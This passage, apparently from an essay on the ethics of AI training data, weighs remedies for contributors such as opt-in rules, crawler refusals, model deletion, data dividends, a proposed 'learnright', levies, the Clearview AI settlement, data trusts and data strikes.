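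Even when the benefits justify training, they do not justify whatever terms the developer chooses. A hospital that saves thousands of lives still has to pay its nurses properly, and a government that takes a farmer's field to build the hospital has to pay for the land. A developer that defends its terms by citing the benefits to a billion users would have to show that those users would lose the benefits if it treated contributors better. This would be hard to show in the case of the chatbot user, since developers already offer the same chatbot to people who switch training off. It would be easier in the case of the forum writers if finding and paying millions of them individually cost more than the model could earn, but the developer could still pay them as a group.

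## What remedy does each account call for?

Paying contributors as a group might satisfy the forum writers, but it would do nothing for the bystander. Allen Wood thought there were two ways to respond to exploitation, interference and redistribution. Interference stops the exploiter, as a minimum wage stops an employer from paying less. Redistribution strengthens the people he exploits, so that they can turn down bad offers. Susser applies the distinction to technology companies. A ban on behavioural advertising would be interference, and a rule that made it easier to move to a rival platform would be redistribution. Competition law can do both, because it weakens a monopoly and gives its users alternatives.

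Redistribution in Wood's sense has to make people better able to refuse a bad deal, so it takes more than a payment. A worker with savings can refuse a bad job, but a small bonus paid afterwards comes too late to help. Developers have already trained on most contributors' data, and a cheque for that past use would not make those contributors any more able to refuse next time.

### Opt-in defaults

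An opt-in rule is a mild form of interference, since the developer can still train on conversations but has to ask first. Apple introduced a similar rule in 2021, requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people who saw the question refused, so much of the tracking had evidently depended on not asking them. Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022.

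If most chatbot users also refused, developers would have to offer users something for their conversations, such as a discount, and how much to pay for the data would become a real question. But an opt-in rule helps only people the developer can ask, which leaves out the bystander and the illustrator.

### Do crawlers obey refusals?

The illustrator's refusal has to be somewhere a crawler will read it, which usually means a website's robots.txt file. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that only 10.6% of the million most popular sites use this file to fully block GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. It also cites an estimate that website-building software or search-optimisation tools wrote at least 10% of robots.txt files. In those cases the file may record a software company's default rather than anyone's decision.

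Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, observed 130 bots on 36 websites run by their university. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI scrapers complied more than search engine crawlers but less than search-optimisation bots, and some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a respectable bot's name. Kim and colleagues also describe a smaller study of seven AI bots. The operators of six had promised that their bots would obey robots.txt, and the bots did. ByteDance had made no such promise about the seventh, Bytespider, which ignored the file.

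Other figures look worse. Digiday reports that, according to the company TollBit, 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt rules. TollBit sells licensing and bot monitoring, so it has an interest in the result. Its count also includes bots that fetch a page when a chatbot user asks about it. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) separates these page fetchers from training crawlers. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to its page fetcher, because a person requested the page, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. There is therefore only fairly weak evidence that the best-known companies' training crawlers routinely ignore refusals. Less reputable scrapers are a bigger problem, and developers can obtain the copies those scrapers make.

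Even a crawler that follows opt-outs will miss many of them. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion among copyright specialists, describes two problems that copyright owners raised with the US Copyright Office. The information attached to a picture can disappear as the picture moves between sites, and the owner does not control every site that shows it. In a draft report in May 2025, the Office largely agreed, concluding that an opt-out system conflicts with the principle that using someone's work requires consent.

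European law gives legal effect to a refusal, but it is unclear what form the refusal must take. Rendle and colleagues discuss a 2024 case in which a Hamburg court suggested that an ordinary sentence in a website's terms could count as machine-readable. An appeal court disagreed in December 2025, finding that software at the time of the copying could not reliably act on such a sentence.

Refusing AI crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) tracked news publishers' traffic for 24 weeks before and after they blocked the crawlers. PPC Land reports that the publishers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and that the loss included human readers. Robots.txt lets a site refuse crawlers but not set a price for access, which is why *terms.txt* (2026) describes it as a preference signal being used as a licensing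 system.

Some companies now enforce refusals instead of just announcing them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can stop a crawler from loading a page. Since 15 September 2026, it has blocked training crawlers by default from pages with advertisements on sites new to its service. This helps website owners considerably, but not people who post on somebody else's platform.

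### Deleting data and models

A refusal does not affect models that developers have already trained. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the facial recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. Everalbum had said it would apply facial recognition only if customers switched it on, but most of them could not switch it off. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

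Deletion addresses the complaint that a wrongdoer keeps its gains, and a modest fine does not. But the FTC acted because the companies had misled people or broken a children's privacy law, so it would be harder to require deletion from a developer that scraped public pages and promised nothing. The deleted models were also specialised, so few people lost anything they relied on. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy its pirated copies of their books but not the models it had trained.

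Deletion is a greater threat to Clearview because its facial recognition database is its product. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company is contesting a fine from Britain's privacy regulator and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business. People who think nobody should sell a search engine for strangers' faces would see that as a reason to support the order.

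Researchers in machine unlearning look for ways to remove one person's data from a model and keep the rest. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this requires by dividing the data into portions and training a separate model on each. When somebody asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose portion included that person's data. This approach does not suit large language models well, because each one learns from all its data together.

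Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft further trained a language model until it seemed to forget the Harry Potter books. Such forgetting can be shallow. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). On average, models that had kept their general abilities still retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the models' internal numbers, a common way to save memory.

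Even shallow unlearning would help the bystander, because she mainly wants the model not to repeat her message. Unlearning would help the illustrator less, because she could still lose clients to the model even if it retained nothing from her portfolio.

### What would each person get?

If developers cannot undo the training, they could pay people for their data. In 2019, California governor Gavin Newsom proposed a "data dividend", under which technology companies would share their profits with the people whose data they use. Fabio Paglieri, who compared training data to petrol, reports that nobody had put such a scheme into practice by early 2024. He identifies two obstacles: working out what one person's data is worth, and tracing data back to the person it came from.

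A third issue is the likely size of the payment. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. A 5% levy on that would raise $1 billion a year. Nobody knows how many people contributed to the training data, but the 1.2 billion who use OpenAI's products each week are a reasonable low estimate, since many people who never use ChatGPT have written something that a scraper copied. Split equally among at least that many people, the levy would pay each of them less than a dollar a year.

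$20 billion × 5% ÷ 1.2 billion people ≈ $0.83 per person per year

OpenAI's revenue has probably grown a good deal since then, but even at $100 billion each person would get only about $4. If the company handed over the whole $20 billion, each person would get less than $17. Payments could instead vary with Shapley value, but someone whose value was a hundred times the average would get $83 from the levy on $20 billion, which would not replace an illustrator's lost commissions.

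For most people, then, an individual dividend would be a token, and sending it might cost more than it was worth. Courts have faced the same problem in privacy cases. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* describes a $62 million settlement over location data that pays lawyers and outside organisations but not the people whose data Google collected. A divided appeal court accepted that paying everyone directly would be "infeasible".

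A billion dollars a year would pay for 20,000 grants of $50,000 if it were pooled rather than divided into individual payments. Pooling would also help the language community. If a speech model earned $1 million a year and the developer gave a fifth of that to 4,000 speakers, each would get $50, but together they could hire several teachers.

### Licences and a "learnright"

Individual payment works better when there are fewer contributors and each has supplied something substantial. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, partly on pictures in its stock library, and in 2023 it began paying the photographers and illustrators a bonus. The bonus partly met a complaint about free riding, but artists who did not want to help build an image generator could not opt out, because Adobe took the view that its terms already allowed the training.

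Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training, which the law would add to copyright holders' existing rights. It would not restrict people who learn from the work. In their view, treating AI differently from people is justified because AI systems process information much faster and more cheaply, and current copyright policy favours mechanical processing of texts over human engagement with them.

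A learnright is closer than a dividend to what Wood meant by redistribution, because the illustrator could refuse or hold out for a better price. Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to give copyright holders a reasonable share because AI can learn from so many sources. But having so many sources also lets a developer turn to someone else, which lowers the price of an ordinary illustrator's portfolio. Large publishers with archives that are hard to replace would do best.

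The forum writer might soon lose her learnright, because her platform could require users to hand it over as a condition of posting, much as it already requires a broad licence. To protect her, the law would have to stop platforms from taking the right through standard terms, or at least guarantee her a share of whatever the platform earned from it. The bystander technically has copyright in her message, but she wants privacy, and a royalty would not give her that.

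### Taxes and levies

Paglieri contrasts the data dividend, which he calls "the American way", with digital service taxes, "the European way". A dividend amounts to a private sale between each user and a company. A government collects a digital service tax from technology companies for everyone's benefit. It can base the tax on how many users a company has in the country, so it does not have to put a value on anyone's posts. At least 38 countries had such taxes by the end of 2023.

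These taxes are workable, but most were not designed with AI training in mind. Britain's takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and the money goes into the general budget. The taxes are also politically vulnerable, because most of the companies that pay are American and the United States has threatened retaliation. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, to restart trade talks.

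A levy can direct money to a particular group. Many European countries add a small charge to devices used to copy music and films, then pass the money to artists through collecting societies, which gather and share out royalties. A similar charge on AI companies could support illustrators without anyone having to trace a picture's influence on a model.

A general tax suits a complaint about inequality, and a levy for artists suits one about free riding. Neither gives anyone a right to refuse the use of their data for training. A levy on training could even make refusal harder, since a company that has paid it can say it has met its obligations.

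### The Clearview settlement

People who sued Clearview AI for scraping their photographs negotiated an unusual form of payment, often described as a 23% stake in the company, that would not have made them ordinary shareholders. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court judgment, sets out the terms. If Clearview went public, merged or was sold, it would pay the class a sum equal to a 23% stake as of September 2023, which later investment could dilute. A retired judge acting for the class could instead sell that claim to someone else. He could also demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027.

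The lawyers chose this arrangement because Clearview had little cash. The mediator said the company could not pay even tens of millions of dollars, so a victory in court might only have bankrupted it. The settlement put no new limits on the company's use of people's faces. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a group of states called this inherently unfair and wanted at least an opt-out for everyone in the country.

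The trial judge approved the deal in March 2025. In her order, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Northern District of Illinois), she put the stake's value at $51.75 million and expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. After lawyers' fees of 39.1%, about $31.5 million would remain, an average of roughly $250 to $485 per claim. That is far more than 83 cents, but only because so few people claimed. The class included almost anyone in the United States whose face was online. If 200 million people had claimed, each would have received about 16 cents.

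The class now has no stake, because in July 2026 the appeals court cancelled the approval of the deal and sent the case back. Under the deal, people in Illinois would have received ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had represented that last group separately in the negotiations. All eight of the original class representatives had also refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had replaced them with four people who accepted it.

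Two class members objected on deeper grounds that the settlement tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they were suing to stop. They quoted a law review article's phrase, "transforming victims into shareholders". Hamilton called such criticisms thoughtful but found nothing inherently wrong with the stake or the lack of an injunction. The legal claims for stopping Clearview were weak, and he thought legislators should decide whether such a business should exist.

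That is a reasonable view of what a court should require from a compromise, but it does not answer the moral objection. A stake is a good remedy for someone whose only complaint is that she helped create a valuable company and got nothing. If she objects to strangers identifying her from a photograph, a stake would not stop them, and she would earn money each time they did it.

### Bargaining, data trusts and data strikes

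One person's refusal rarely affects a developer, so contributors who want better terms usually have to act together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won rules on how studios could use AI to write scripts. The agreement left open whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that this was forbidden. Unlike the forum writer, the screenwriters had employers that needed them back at work. Freelance illustrators in the United States may be breaking competition law if they agree on a minimum price.

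Collecting societies avoid part of this problem because they already license work for thousands of people. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025. Songwriters choose whether to take part, so the licence addresses consent as well as payment.

A data trust would go further and let a trustee control a group's data, with a legal duty to act in the group's interest. The trustee could refuse some uses, charge for others and check that developers kept their promises, which few individuals have time to do. Working examples are scarce, although Te Hiku Media does much of this for its recordings. A trust is probably the best remedy for a small language, because the speakers care about who controls the model and not just about money. A trust for forum writers around the world would have more trouble showing that it represented them.

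In a data strike, people stop supplying data to a company or demand that it delete what it has. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against a film recommendation system and concluded that they could be effective if enough people joined. A language model is a harder target, since the developer has already copied years of the strikers' writing and can buy more from somebody else. Strikers could make a model go out of date or deprive it of new conversations, but they could not remove what it had already learned.

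In June 2023, thousands of Reddit forums went private in something close to a strike against new charges for access to the site's data. Reddit had partly justified the charges by pointing to AI developers' use of the data. The protest mostly hurt users of independent apps and ordinary readers. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace them if they kept their forums closed.

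Artists can also resist with Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago that changes pictures in ways people barely notice but that can make a model trained on them confuse dogs with cats. Its makers wanted to make scraping without permission expensive enough that developers would prefer to buy licences. In 2025 other researchers published a method for detecting and removing the changes, so an illustrator can't rely on the tool to protect her portfolio.

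### Can payment make up for a refusal?

Suppose a novelist prints a refusal of AI training in her book, and a developer trains on it anyway and sends her a fair fee. The fee largely settles her complaint if it was about money. But if she did not want to help build the model, the fee doesn't undo the wrong, just as rent wouldn't if a stranger stayed in her holiday cottage after she had told him not to. Wood's concern about degradation also remains, because the developer treated her wishes as something it could override by paying.

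Payment can also make the practice look legitimate. Once developers pay a standard rate, people who still object may seem to be holding out for more money, and a court or regulator may consider the matter settled because a price exists. This is a reason to be careful about what a payment covers, since it could cover past training without giving the developer permission for the next model.

However, we do not always think people should be able to refuse. In the United States, anyone can record a new version of a published song by paying a fee set by law, whether or not the songwriter approves. Few people think this degrades songwriters, who have already offered the song to the public and still get paid. A similar compulsory licence could be acceptable for advice about leaking taps. It would be much harder to defend for details of the bystander's illness or the chatbot user's marriage, which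 neither person offered to the public.

Interference can also backfire, as Wood warned. A total ban on chatbots trained on unlicensed data would hurt users who now depend on them for work or study. It might hurt small languages as well, if developers found asking permission too much trouble and left those languages out.

But developers could still build chatbots if training without permission were banned. In *The Common Pile* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences and trained two small language models on it. The models performed about as well as Meta's models of similar size from 2023. Under such a ban, users would have had worse chatbots, perhaps much worse at first, though developers could have narrowed the gap by buying licences. If lawmakers applied the ban only to future training and gave developers time to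 adjust, people could keep using existing models in the meantime. Companies that had trained without permission would then keep an advantage over newcomers who had to pay for data, unless those companies also paid for the data they had already used.
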